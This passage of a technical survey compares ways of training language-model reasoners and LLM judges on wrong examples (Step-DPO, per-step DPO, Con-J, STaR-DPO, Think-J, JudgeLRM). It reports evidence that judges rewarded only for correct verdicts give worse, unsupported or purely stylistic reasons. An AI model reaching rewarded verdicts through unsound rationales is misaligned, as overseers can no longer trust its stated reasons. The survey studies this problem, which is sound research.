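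−log σ(β[log π(s⁺|x, s_<k) − log π_ref(s⁺|x, s_<k)] − β[log π(s⁻|x, s_<k) − log π_ref(s⁻|x, s_<k)])

The correct steps before the error are now part of the input, so training neither rewards nor penalises them. Finding the first wrong step is difficult. Xu, Mao and colleagues, in *Full-Step-DPO* (2025), object that Step-DPO relies on people or GPT-4 to find it and ignores every other step. They train a model to score each step and use the scores to weight the whole chain. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes methods that find the wrong step by experiment. Some rewrite a suspect step to see whether the outcome changes, and others continue from an alternative step to check that it leads to success.

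### Estimating what each step is worth

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, measure each step by what happens after it. They stop a solution after step i, let a model complete it several times and count how often the answer is right. That success rate is the step's value, Q_i. The step's advantage is the change it makes:

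A_i = Q_i − Q_(i−1)

Suppose a solver writes out Answer 1 to the soldiers' problem and has an 80% chance of success before it starts. The values below are invented.

| Step | Value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Three days at 350 metres is 1,050 | 0.85 | +0.05 |
| That leaves 1,400 metres | 0.02 | −0.83 |
| Half of 1,400 is 700 a day | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The whole penalty falls on the subtraction step. The last step is correct arithmetic on a wrong number, and its advantage is zero because the solution was already bound to fail.

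The main experiments use a simpler procedure called per-step DPO. It finds the first step with the lowest value in a wrong solution, cuts the solution off there and uses the shortened version as the rejected example. The preferred example is a complete correct solution. The penalty therefore doesn't apply to the steps after the mistake. As the algorithm is written, though, the penalty still applies to the sound steps before the mistake, which Step-DPO doesn't penalize.

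Setlur and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems and solutions in the style of GSM8K and MATH, then trained DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama2-7B on them. Adding per-step DPO improved accuracy as much as supervised fine-tuning on eight times as many problems. Ordinary DPO on arbitrary pairs of right and wrong solutions did no better than supervised fine-tuning, even after they tuned β.

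Using eight times the data improves accuracy by much less than a factor of eight, because the error rate falls slowly as problems are added. It fell roughly in proportion to D^(−0.15) on GSM8K and D^(−0.05) on MATH, where D is the number of problems. Eight times the data therefore means about 27% fewer errors on GSM8K (8^(−0.15) ≈ 0.73) and 10% fewer on MATH (8^(−0.05) ≈ 0.90). Training on the model's own right solutions had already given the equivalent of twice the data, so the wrong solutions account for a further factor of four.

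The method can also catch what Setlur and colleagues call spurious steps, which are bad steps in solutions that end correctly. In one of their examples, Betty wants a $100 wallet and has half the money. One step in the model's solution gives the total she needs as $200, but the later steps don't use this figure and the final answer is right. A model that imitates such solutions may learn to associate the useless step with the good one after it. To test this, Setlur and colleagues inserted spurious steps into correct solutions and trained a model on them. It did worse than the model they started from, and per-step DPO then improved its accuracy by over 6%. An extended version of the method, which also cuts correct solutions off at a low-value step and rejects the shortened versions, lowered the error rate on MATH further.

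With this extended version, a judge's training could reject right verdicts that rest on bad reasons, but the estimates would often miss the bad reasons. For example, Con-J called the wrong answer accurate and still chose the other one. If Con-J usually chooses correctly after writing that sentence, the sentence has a high value even though it is false. Setlur and colleagues describe the same failure in solvers. When a model often reaches the right answer after a spurious step, the estimate for that step is too high and training reinforces it.

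They reduce this problem by counting a step as recoverable if any of five completions succeeds. This rule makes the estimates less noisy in maths, but it would be useless for a judge with two options, since at least one of five random guesses would almost always be right.

### Selecting tokens without labels

Pei and colleagues go down to single tokens and dispense with labels altogether. Their method, Negative Self-Distillation, compares how a model reads its own solution under a normal prompt and under a bad one. For each problem it does the following:

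1. The model writes one solution, which may be right or wrong.
2. The model reads the problem and the solution, then writes an instruction that should cause flawed reasoning, such as to act as a careless reasoner.
3. A frozen copy of the original model calculates the probability of each token in the solution twice, without the instruction (p_ref) and with it (p_neg).
4. Each token gets a gate, G = max(0, p_neg − p_ref), which is above zero only if the bad instruction made the token more likely.
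5. Training minimises the following loss, added up over the tokens, where p is the current model's probability for the token and α is 0.01:

G / (2 − p) + α p_ref log(p_ref / p)

The first term is the bounded penalty described earlier, multiplied by the gate. A comma with a probability of 0.99 under both prompts has a gate of zero, so it receives no penalty. If the instruction raises the probability of a premature "So" from 0.20 to 0.60, the gate is 0.40. With p at 0.20, the penalty pushes the token's logit down by about 0.02, a tenth of the push from the plain unlikelihood loss. The second term is meant to keep the model close to its original predictions.

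Pei and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on MATH problems and tested them in non-thinking mode on seven benchmarks. The average score rose by 2.3 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 7.5 for the 4-billion and 6.0 for the 8-billion. A method that trains the model to imitate the responses it gives when shown the right answer gained only 0.3 to 1.1 points, although it uses labels.

The penalty probably doesn't work by singling out reasoning errors. On the 4-billion model, replacing the careless-reasoner instruction with an irrelevant Wikipedia article, which describes no flaw to avoid, also gave competitive results. The paper also sorts tokens into "style" and "task" tokens. In the three versions of the gate that it measures, the average style token got 2.6 to 3.5 times as much weight as the average task token, an improvement on the imitation method's 5.4 times.

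The model visibly learned to check itself. On three sets of competition problems, its use of words such as "Wait" rose from 3.6 to 7.5 per response. This habit is useful and could explain much of the gain even if the model learned nothing about any particular mistake.

The second term may also contribute. For each token the model wrote, it raises the logit in proportion to α p_ref (1 − p). Averaged over the model's own samples, this favours tokens that were already likely under the original model, so it can sharpen predictions as well as stabilise them. Training collapsed when Pei and colleagues removed the term, but that test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the penalty.

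### Informative pairs and safe pairs

Closely matching the two sides of a pair is the best way to isolate a mistake, but Razin and colleagues found the most likelihood displacement in pairs whose two sides had the most similar hidden embeddings. These findings conflict on how similar the two sides should be.

The effect of similarity depends on where it occurs. Suppose the right solution reads "950 metres remain, so they need 475 a day" and the rejected copy changes 950 to 940. As with the two judgements about the soldiers, the trouble can start with the words both solutions share after that number. Ending both traces at the changed number would avoid this, and Step-DPO comes close by ending them after one step. Some risk would remain at the number itself if 950 and 940 have similar vectors in the model's final layer, as "No" and "Never" do.

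Setlur and colleagues tried pairing each right solution with a very different wrong one, measuring the difference by the number of edits needed to turn one into the other. This worked somewhat better than ordinary DPO on arbitrary pairs, as the displacement results would suggest, but not as well as per-step DPO. Locating the mistake therefore helped more than keeping the two solutions far apart.

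The comparison doesn't settle the matter, because the number of edits barely predicted displacement in Razin and colleagues' experiments. Per-step DPO also changes both how similar the pair is and where the rejected solution ends. In PORT, training on nearly identical steps with changed digits can improve accuracy, but accuracy can rise even while right solutions lose probability. A cleaner experiment would vary the similarity of the pairs while holding the mistake and its position fixed, and track the probability of the right trace as well as accuracy.

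### A comparison on evaluators

These experiments all trained models to answer questions, but Wang and colleagues at Salesforce compared two sources of negatives for training judges. They trained two 8-billion-parameter judges on preferred judgements from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. One judge's rejected judgements came from the same 70B model, and the other's came from the weaker Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

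| Source of rejected judgements | Accuracy on pairs | Same verdict after swapping the answers' order | Accuracy on yes-or-no judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 70B model | 78.8 | 85.9 | 85.5 |
| Weaker 8B model | 77.6 | 80.7 | 84.5 |

The judge did better when the chosen and rejected judgements came from the same model. The difference in accuracy is small, but the five-point difference in consistency is stronger evidence. When the rejected judgements come from a weaker model, a judge can lower the loss by imitating the 70B model's writing, which wouldn't help it ignore the order of the answers.

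The result is more surprising because the 8B model's mistakes should have been safer to penalise. The finished 8B judge was trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If the two judges compared here were too, they might have written judgements like the 8B model's themselves, so the squeezing effect should have been milder. Any such benefit was apparently too small to make up for the less informative contrast.

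The Salesforce recipe also includes a supervised term, which may make closely matched judgements safe to use. The comparison didn't test this, because it varied only the source of the negatives.

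## Do judges trained on wrong judgements give better verdicts?

Judges usually give better verdicts when they learn from wrong judgements as well as right ones. In the direct comparisons below, they beat judges that only imitated right judgements by anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 percentage points. However, the biggest gaps come from comparisons in which the judges trained only by imitation did suspiciously badly, and much of the improvement doesn't depend on the reasons the judge writes.

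### Con-J with and without wrong judgements

In *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment* (2025), the conference version of the Con-J paper, Ye, Li and colleagues trained judges on about 120,000 comparisons of creative writing, 50,000 of maths solutions and 50,000 of code. For each comparison, one person chose the better answer and another checked the choice. The table shows how often each version of the judge agreed with the human choices on new comparisons.

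| Judge | Creative writing | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| SFT on right judgements only | 54.6 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| Con-J without hints | 61.3 | 77.4 | 68.2 |
| Con-J without the supervised term | 72.2 | 81.3 | 70.3 |
| Con-J without rationales | 72.6 | 84.1 | 71.0 |
| Con-J | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |
| Scalar reward model | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.4 |

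Con-J beat the SFT version by 18 points on creative writing, 21 on maths and 7 on code. Much of this gain came from the hints. They may have helped mainly by adding comparisons the model consistently got wrong, rather than because a judgement written on false instructions is an especially good negative example.

Some negatives taught the judge to be brief. The judge had 512 tokens for each judgement, and Ye and colleagues counted a judgement as wrong if it ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict. When they left these cases out of the negatives, the judge's output kept getting longer during training.

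The version without the supervised term shows evidence of likelihood displacement in a judge. In all three domains, right judgements on the test comparisons were less likely after training than before. Their average implied reward under DPO (β times the change in log-probability) was −0.46 for code, −0.73 for creative writing and −2.37 for maths. Accuracy suffered only in maths, where displacement was largest, which fits the earlier finding that displacement can be harmless.

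Ye and colleagues credit the supervised term with preventing the damage in maths, but they gave it a weight of only one millionth. If β was 0.1, the usual value, DPO's weight was 50,000 times as large at the start of training. Such a small term seems unlikely to add 3.7 points, so part of the difference may be variation between training runs.

### Does imitation teach only the wording?

The SFT judge's poor results are consistent with Ye and colleagues' concern that a model trained to imitate sentences such as "answer 1 has logical errors" learns the wording more than which answer to name. If DPO pairs that sentence with "answer 2 has logical errors" on the same input, the shared words largely cancel out, so training acts mainly on the choice of number.

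This is a good description of a single update, but it doesn't hold for the average of many. Let g be the gradient of a judgement's log-probability, and p the chance that the judge's verdict on a given input is right. Averaged over everything the judge might write, g is zero, because the probabilities must always add up to one. Splitting that average into right and wrong judgements gives

p × E[g | right] + (1 − p) × E[g | wrong] = 0

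SFT follows E[g | right]. DPO's first step follows the difference between the two averages, which the equation above simplifies:

E[g | right] − E[g | wrong] = E[g | right] / (1 − p)

So when trained on its own samples, the judge initially changes in the same average direction under DPO as under SFT. In both cases, the effects of wording unrelated to the verdict cancel out.

DPO gets a clearer signal than SFT. If the judge is right 60% of the time, the average difference between the gradients of the two judgements in a pair is 2.5 times as large as SFT's average gradient. The random variation from wording is only about 1.4 times as large, assuming that the two judgements vary independently and by similar amounts, so SFT would need about three times as many examples to get an equally clear signal. This advantage seems too small to explain why SFT added 0.8 points to the untrained judge's accuracy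 on maths while Con-J added 21.6.

The calculation covers only the first step, on one input, with judgements the model wrote without hints. Later in SFT on a fixed set of judgements, the model can start to memorise their wording, as Ye and colleagues fear. Hinted judgements also break the assumption, because the model might rarely write them under the ordinary prompt.

A simpler possibility is that training hardly changed the SFT judge, which gained only one or two points in each domain. In the conference paper, Ye and colleagues give Con-J's learning rate as 5 × 10⁻⁷ and don't give a separate one for the SFT version. In the 2024 version, they gave a rate 18 times as high, with identical accuracy figures. If they trained the SFT judge at the lower rate, it may have needed a higher one. The experiment is good evidence that DPO works for judges, but it doesn't show how well imitation could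 have worked.

### Stronger forms of imitation

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) compares several kinds of imitation. It starts from STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a method in which a model writes reasoning and then trains on the attempts that reached the right answer.

STaR discards wrong attempts, but V-STaR (2024) used them to train a verifier, a model that picks the best of several solutions to a problem. It applied DPO to pairs of right and wrong solutions, then scored each solution by its probability under the resulting model. The negatives were wrong solutions, not wrong judgements, and the verifier wrote no reasons for its scores.

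Mahan and colleagues applied the same idea to judgements. Their STaR-SFT judge trained only on judgements with the right verdict, while their STaR-DPO judge trained on the contrast between these and judgements with the wrong verdict. Both started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained for three rounds, each on a new third of the data. A third judge, the rationalizer, trained by SFT on rationales a model wrote after being told the right verdict.

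The researchers trained one set of judges on UltraFeedback, which covers general requests, and another on UltraInteract, which covers maths, code and logic. They tested each set on new comparisons from the dataset it was trained on and on RewardBench, a separate benchmark. Each verdict was the majority vote of 32 samples.

| Judge | UltraFeedback | RewardBench, after UltraFeedback | UltraInteract | RewardBench, after UltraInteract |
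|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 67.8 | 77.8 | 68.8 | 77.8 |
| STaR-SFT | 67.4 | 77.1 | 80.1 | 72.0 |
| Rationalizer | 73.2 | 69.5 | 90.8 | 58.2 |
| STaR-DPO | 73.6 | 82.6 | 90.2 | 79.2 |

These are the figures after the third round. The main text reports 73.9% on UltraFeedback and 81.9% on RewardBench for STaR-DPO, and in one place reports 75.2% on RewardBench for the untrained judge.

On UltraFeedback, training a judge to imitate right judgements produced no gain, but adding wrong judgements to the training data gained about six points. On UltraInteract, imitation gained 11 points and adding wrong judgements gained another 10. Imitation can therefore teach a judge a lot, at least on problems with definite answers.

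In one example, a user asks for two animals that live in the ocean. One answer is "Dolphin and shark", and the other lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained judge chooses the longer list because it is more detailed. STaR-DPO also faults the short answer for lacking detail, but chooses it because the user asked for two animals. This is a single example that the researchers picked, so it can't show how often this happens.

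The rationalizer matched STaR-DPO on both training datasets without training on any wrong judgements. One likely reason is that it received the right verdict for every comparison, so it could learn even from those the original judge got wrong. Its learning rate also appears to have been 20 times that of STaR-SFT. But it did worse than the untrained judge on RewardBench. Mahan and colleagues suspect that its rationales were too different from what the judge would normally write. The higher learning rate could also have contributed by moving the model further from its original abilities.

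Another experiment improved STaR-SFT by taking its first round of examples from GPT-4. The judge wrote its own examples in the next two rounds, and its accuracy on UltraFeedback rose from 62.9% after the first round to 71.7% after the third. That closes about 70% of the gap between ordinary STaR-SFT and STaR-DPO. On RewardBench, the same judge reached 78.3%, which closes only about a fifth of the gap, even though it had help from GPT-4 and STaR-DPO did not.

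Training on wrong judgements helps most clearly on unfamiliar data. After training on UltraInteract, STaR-DPO scored 87.2% on RewardBench's reasoning problems, compared with 76.6% for the untrained judge. A judge that had only learned to avoid the wording of rejected rationales would be unlikely to improve this much on a different benchmark. But accuracy on the rest of RewardBench fell from 78.0% to 75.0%.

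### How much comes from the verdict alone

The Salesforce judges learned from three kinds of pairs, and Wang and colleagues measured what two of them contributed. Two kinds consisted of full judgements and bare verdicts. The third, which made up 15% of the 680,000 pairs, came from a reversed task called response deduction, in which the judge reads a correct judgement and reconstructs the answers it was about. The original answers are the preferred output and a weaker model's reconstruction is the rejected one, so the negatives in these pairs aren't wrong judgements.

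The table shows average results for the 8-billion-parameter judge. The last column gives the correlation between its scores and reference scores from people or GPT-4.

| Training | Choosing the better answer | Yes-or-no judgements | Scoring an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 82.4 | 0.55 |
| SFT only | 73.2 | 82.8 | 0.66 |
| SFT and DPO, without bare verdicts | 76.3 | 84.3 | 0.68 |
| SFT and DPO, without response deduction | 80.3 | 84.8 | 0.70 |
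| SFT and DPO, all three kinds | 80.9 | 85.4 | 0.68 |

Training added 9.6 points to the judge's accuracy at choosing the better answer, and removing the bare verdicts from the training data reduced that gain by 4.6 points. The amount of data is unlikely to explain this, because 578,000 pairs remained. The judge wrote a rationale before each verdict in these tests, so training on verdicts without rationales improved even the verdicts it gave after writing one.

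Wang and colleagues explain this by dilution, and DPO's loss shows how severe dilution can be. With β at 0.1, the weight on a pair's gradient falls by nearly half once the gap in log-probability between the two judgements has grown by 10. If both judgements are 100 tokens long, the gap grows that much when each token of the preferred one becomes about 5% more likely and each token of the rejected one about 5% less likely. The judge can make those changes almost entirely through wording. If each judgement is only a one-token verdict, the odds of the right verdict against the wrong one must grow about 22,000-fold to have the same effect.

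The rationale also adds little to accuracy when the trained judge gives its verdicts. The 8-billion-parameter judge lost less than one point of accuracy in choosing between answers when it was told to skip the rationale. Similarly, a version of Con-J trained and tested without rationales was about as accurate as the full version. On maths and code, the scalar reward model, which writes no text, also came within a point of Con-J.

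The rationale matters much more before training. Mahan and colleagues found that untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Salesforce trained into its smallest judge, chose the better UltraFeedback answer 52.3% of the time without a rationale and 67.8% with one. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks and prompts were different and majority voting raised the 67.8% figure. Still, it suggests that training lets the network reach most verdicts directly from the two answers.

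Ye and colleagues suggest that their rationales added little accuracy because the answers often already contain the necessary reasoning. Rationales may help more when a judge scores a single answer. On that task, the correlation for the 8-billion-parameter Salesforce judge fell from 0.68 to 0.58 without a rationale. Wang and colleagues point out that a judge comparing two answers can use each as context for the other, which a judge scoring a single answer can't do.

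If shared wording is what holds imitation back, SFT should work well on bare verdicts, which have no wording to imitate. It did for Mahan and colleagues. Their judge, trained by SFT to output only the right letter, scored 73% to 74% on UltraFeedback, about the same as STaR-DPO, and about 94% on UltraInteract, slightly better. With only two possible verdicts, raising the probability of one lowers the probability of the other, so SFT already does much of what a penalty would do.

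However, that judge transferred less well. After training on UltraInteract, it scored 70.8% on RewardBench's reasoning problems, below both the untrained judge and STaR-DPO. The rationales may be more useful for new kinds of problems than for familiar ones. Ye and colleagues found something similar when they deliberately biased the training data.

The smaller Salesforce judges' gains may also overstate what a judge can learn from its own mistakes, because their examples came from a much stronger model. The 70-billion-parameter judge started from the same model that wrote the full judgements, and its accuracy rose from 80.8% to 84.3% with the same prompts before and after training. It had less room to improve than the smaller judges, but its gain is probably the better guide for developers who have no stronger model to learn from.

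### Judges trained to reason at length

In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) first trained judges by SFT on 707 difficult comparisons, with reasoning by DeepSeek-R1. They then trained them further on one of two larger datasets and compared methods. In one version of Think-J, the judge writes a judgement and a second model, the critic, writes one with the opposite verdict. The right judgement becomes the preferred example for DPO and the wrong one becomes the rejected example, with a supervised term added. The other version uses GRPO and rewards the judge for a right verdict, a correct format and a good estimate of how much better the winning answer is.

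The table gives accuracy on RewardBench. HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2 are the two larger datasets, and all the training included the 707 comparisons.

| Training | Llama-3-8B, HH-RLHF | Llama-3-8B, HelpSteer2 | Qwen2.5-7B, HH-RLHF | Qwen2.5-7B, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 707 comparisons only | 76.5 | 76.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| SFT on bare verdicts | 72.2 | 54.6 | 77.0 | 83.5 |
| SFT on right judgements with reasoning | 72.2 | 74.8 | 79.7 | 79.8 |
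| Think-J | 81.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 | 85.3 |

Training a judge to imitate thousands more right judgements, along with their reasoning, didn't improve on training with the first 707 in any setting. Think-J beat this kind of imitation, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), by 2 to 9 points. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the wrong judgements, because the SFT judge learned from the same data that the critic helped to build.

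The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of training on wrong judgements, because each Think-J score is the better of the DPO and GRPO results. GRPO also differs from SFT in that the judge keeps writing new judgements and gets additional rewards. In the DPO version, the critic writes the negative example whenever the judge is right, so a judge that is usually right can lower the loss partly by avoiding the critic's style. This risk is smaller than with an unrelated model, because the critic and the judge learned from the same 707 comparisons.

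SFT on bare verdicts gave very uneven results here, so its success in the experiments by Mahan and colleagues may not be typical. The 54.6% for Llama on HelpSteer2 is well below the 68.8% the model scored before any training. The trained model did worse than chance on safety and reasoning, which looks more like a failed training run than a limit of the method.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, compared GRPO with SFT on the JudgeLM dataset, which has labels from GPT-4. Most of the reward depends on the verdict, with +2 for ranking the two answers correctly and −1.5 for ranking them wrongly. The minus sign makes no difference by itself, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, and 1 and 0 would give the responses the same weights for this part of the reward.

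| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4's labels (JudgeLM) | Agreement with people's labels (PandaLM) |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, SFT | 83.6 | 70.6 |
| 3B, GRPO | 83.7 | 77.7 |
| 7B, SFT | 82.0 | 73.6 |
| 7B, GRPO | 83.7 | 78.3 |

GRPO's advantage over SFT was small on the dataset used for training and much larger on PandaLM, a separate test. This resembles STaR-DPO's advantage on RewardBench, but this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the negatives either, because the GRPO judges learned from their own judgements while the SFT judges imitated the ones supplied with the dataset.

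Chen and colleagues also divided PandaLM into five domains and estimated what share of the questions in each requires reasoning to judge. They compared the domains on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. For each 10-percentage-point increase in that share, the improvement from SFT was about four points smaller and the advantage of GRPO over SFT was about two points larger. Five domains are too few to establish a trend, but the pattern is what we would expect if reinforcement learning helps most when the judge has to work out which answer is right.

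## Do the judge's reasons get sounder, or only its verdicts?

Training on verdict labels improves a judge's verdicts more reliably than its reasons. In two reinforcement learning experiments, judges rewarded only for correct verdicts mostly gave worse reasons after training, although the results for one small judge were mixed. DPO results look better but are harder to interpret. Con-J's reasons improved but matched its verdicts less well, and the Salesforce judges wrote good critiques, but there is no score from before training to compare them with. In all of these studies a language model graded the reasons, so the results depend on how it graded them.

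### Two ways to grade a rationale

Wang and colleagues at Qwen, Alibaba's language-model group, compare a judge's reasons with those of human experts. Their measure, rationale consistency, needs two lists for each comparison: the experts' reasons for their choice, and five reasons that the judge gives before its verdict. A second language model, the matcher, scores from 0 to 1 how fully one of the judge's reasons covers one of the experts'. Each of the judge's reasons can count towards only one expert reason, so a single broad remark can't match several. Let S_k be the highest total score that this rule allows for comparison k, n_k the number of expert reasons and N the number of comparisons. Then

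rationale consistency = (1/N) Σ S_k / n_k

The experts gave four reasons when judging the advertisements that o3 and o3-mini compared. The losing response left out the product's name, used hashtags and broke the character limit, while the winning one left out the idea of playing in advance. o3 scored 0.75 because it matched three of these reasons, and o3-mini scored 0 because it matched none.

The expert reasons come from HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which several people compare two responses and explain their choice. GPT-5 split their comments into short, separate points, with an average of 4.4 reasons for each of 1,000 comparisons. The team also collected 207 creative-writing comparisons from different annotators. It used Qwen3 Plus as the matcher when comparing 19 existing models and DeepSeek-R1 when testing the judges it had trained.

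Lai and colleagues, in *R-Align*, ask a simpler question: does the judge's rationale contain the core reason in a reference rationale? They set v to 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and count only the comparisons that the judge got right:

spurious correctness = (right verdicts with v = 0) / (all right verdicts)

A judge with 80 right verdicts, 20 of which miss the core reason, scores 25%, and a lower score is better.

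Gemini 3 Pro writes the reference rationales and decides whether the judge's rationale matches them. For HelpSteer3, it merges the experts' comments into one rationale. The other two benchmarks, RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, have labels but no reasons, so Lai and colleagues tell Gemini which response won and ask it to explain why. If it finds no important difference, they instruct it to justify the label by minor factors such as tone or formatting. Some of these references may therefore be rationalisations, much like the judgements Con-J's developers obtained with hints.

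### What rewards for right verdicts did to the reasons

The Qwen team trained judges with GRPO on HelpSteer3 comparisons, rewarding them only for correct verdicts. Rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21 on HelpSteer3 and from 0.24 to 0.17 on creative writing, which the training didn't cover. The HelpSteer3 drop means the judge matched about 0.9 expert reasons per comparison, down from about 1.1.

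The kind of reason the judge gave changed much more. The share of reasons that cited concrete evidence, such as the location of an error, fell from 93.6% before training to 45.4% after. Another 33% of the reasons after training named a criterion without locating the problem, as in "the code has a logical error", and 22% were generic remarks, such as that one response was more detailed.

Wang and colleagues also had DeepSeek-R1 check each reason for particular flaws. The table shows the percentage of reasons with each flaw.

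| Flaw | Before training | After training on verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Praises one response without comparing it with the other | 17.8 | 62.0 |
| Mentions only style | 3.8 | 26.2 |
| Makes a claim that nobody could check against the responses | 2.3 | 21.2 |
| Claims that a response is more correct without evidence | 1.1 | 12.1 |
| Claims that a response is more relevant without pointing to its content | 1.1 | 10.2 |

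Some of the one-sided praise must have cited evidence, since 62% of the reasons were one-sided and 45% cited evidence. The rise in claims that nobody could check is harder to excuse.

In one of the team's examples, a user asks how to stop a Python code converter from adding certain lines. Response A recommends an option that doesn't exist. The trained judge praised Response A for using the correct option, a mistake it had also made before training. Its one useful remark before training was a doubt about whether the option in Response B existed, and training removed that remark.

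Lai and colleagues trained two Qwen3 judges with the same kind of reward, using PPO instead of GRPO. Each table cell shows the percentage before and after training.

| Judge and benchmark | Right verdicts | Spurious correctness | Right verdicts with matching reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, HelpSteer3 | 72.9 → 72.9 | 45.8 → 44.6 | 39.5 → 40.4 |
| 8B, RewardBench 2 | 82.7 → 89.2 | 24.6 → 25.9 | 62.4 → 66.1 |
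| 8B, PPE-Preference | 62.2 → 63.7 | 45.2 → 47.4 | 34.1 → 33.5 |
| 14B, HelpSteer3 | 74.1 → 75.5 | 40.0 → 46.9 | 44.5 → 40.1 |
| 14B, RewardBench 2 | 87.9 → 88.1 | 20.1 → 29.0 | 70.2 → 62.5 |
| 14B, PPE-Preference | 65.2 → 65.7 | 36.9 → 45.7 | 41.1 → 35.6 |

The 14-billion-parameter judge's reasons got clearly worse. Its verdict accuracy rose by at most 1.4 points, while spurious correctness rose by 7 to 9 points on every benchmark. The smaller judge's results are less clear. On RewardBench 2, its verdict accuracy rose by 6.5 points, and over half of that gain came from verdicts with matching reasons.

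Before training, the larger judge gave better reasons than the smaller one on all three benchmarks. Afterwards the two had similar rates of spurious correctness, so the larger judge had lost its advantage. Training on verdicts may do the most harm to judges whose reasons are already good. The Qwen team's result fits this idea, since its judge initially cited evidence for nearly every reason, but three judges aren't enough to establish it.

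Existing judges vary in the same way. RRM-32B, which another group trained to predict preference labels, was right about as often on HelpSteer3 as the untrained 14-billion-parameter judge, but 59% of its right verdicts had wrong reasons. For RM-R1-Qwen-32B, also trained on preference labels, the figure was only 33%. The two started from different models, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of training, but it shows that a judge trained on labels needn't have unusually poor reasons.

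Neither experiment separates the effects of the penalty and the reward, so either could have caused the decline. The results are evidence about training on verdict labels, not about the penalty alone.

### Con-J's reasons improved, but fitted its verdicts less well

Ye and colleagues examined five versions of Con-J, trained on between 2,000 and 50,000 pairs of right and wrong judgements. They asked GPT-4o to rate each rationale from 1 to 5 for correctness and from 1 to 3 for how well it agreed with Con-J's verdict. As training continued and the verdicts improved, the rationales became more correct but agreed less with the verdicts. They suspect that the verdicts improved faster than the reasons because the labels cover only the verdict.

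The judgement about the soldiers, which never mentions the subtraction error, got 2 out of 5 for correctness and 1 out of 3 for agreement. Another of their examples has the opposite problem, a sound reason with the wrong verdict. A user wants to reverse a list of planets and put the names in lower case. Answer 1 does each step separately and never produces the combined result, while Answer 2 does both together. Con-J's rationale includes the deciding point, that Answer 2 "accurately meets the question's requirements", but its verdict is Answer 1. A filter based on verdicts would make this a negative example.

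The rise in correctness may be partly an artefact, because GPT-4o could rate a rationale higher simply because it leads to the right verdict. Suppose it gives such rationales 4 on average and the others 2. If the share of right verdicts rises from 60% to 80%, the average rating rises from 3.2 to 3.6, even if no rationale has improved. Comparing only the rationales that lead to right verdicts would avoid this.

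Ye and colleagues also left out comparisons where GPT-4o's choice conflicted with the human label. This makes the remaining ratings more trustworthy, but it may have removed many of the hard cases. When GPT-4o judged the answers by itself, it agreed with the human label on 75% of maths comparisons and only 56% of creative-writing ones.

The fall in agreement is harder to attribute to GPT-4o's bias towards right verdicts, which would probably have raised that rating too. Con-J therefore doesn't fully match any of the three possibilities described at the start. Its reasons seem to have improved somewhat, which they wouldn't have if training affected only the verdicts. But if it had just learned to find the deciding flaw, its reasons should support its verdicts more often, not less.

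### The Salesforce judges' critiques

The best evidence that judges' reasons are good comes from Wang and colleagues at Salesforce, who tested their judges' critiques with MetaCritique. GPT-4 breaks each critique into simple statements. Precision is the share of those statements that are factually correct, and recall is the share of a critique written by GPT-4 that they cover. The last column of the table combines the two scores.

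| Source of the critiques | Precision | Recall | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce judge, 70B | 93.1 | 70.5 | 77.6 |
| Salesforce judge, 12B | 89.2 | 68.9 | 74.0 |
| Salesforce judge, 8B | 83.0 | 64.5 | 69.5 |
| Auto-J, 13B | 76.4 | 70.7 | 71.1 |
| Self-taught evaluator, 70B | 77.6 | 59.6 | 63.0 |
| People | 83.2 | 60.7 | 64.0 |

The two larger judges had the highest combined scores, and nearly everything in the largest judge's critiques was correct. Evidently, a judge can be trained on wrong judgements and still write accurate critiques.

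The comparison doesn't include the Llama and NeMo models these judges started from, so it doesn't show whether training helped. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model may have written equally good critiques before training. It also wrote the judgements that all three judges learned from, so the smaller ones may have learned to write better critiques by imitating it. The Self-taught evaluator, another 70-billion-parameter Llama judge whose training included DPO, had a combined score almost 15 points lower, so DPO by itself evidently doesn't guarantee good critiques.

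The method also gives some critiques higher scores for the wrong reasons. Wang and colleagues think Auto-J has high recall because it learned from GPT-4's judgements. A true remark counts towards precision even if it has nothing to do with which answer is better. If Con-J had written only that Answer 2 gets a correct result with a slightly simplified expression, it could have had perfect precision on the soldiers' problem, and only its recall would have shown that it missed the error.

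The results from DPO and reinforcement learning may differ because of how each method trains the judge. The Salesforce judges learned from a fixed set of judgements, and a supervised term kept them close to the wording of the positive examples. In reinforcement learning, the judge keeps writing new judgements, so it can drift towards reasons that no example contained. This is only a guess, because the experiments also used different models, data and measures.

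### Why a good shortcut escapes the penalty

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a judge can learn about reasons from verdict labels. Suppose 60 of every 100 rationales are sound and lead to the right verdict 95% of the time, while the other 40 are unsound and lead to the right verdict half the time.

| Rationale | Right verdict, rewarded | Wrong verdict, penalised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
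| Sound | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Unsound | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 77 | 23 | 100 |

Of the 77 rationales that training rewards, 20 (26%) are unsound, and of the 23 that it penalises, 3 (13%) are sound. The labels are therefore wrong about the reasoning in 23 of 100 cases, but training still rewards sound rationales more often than unsound ones.

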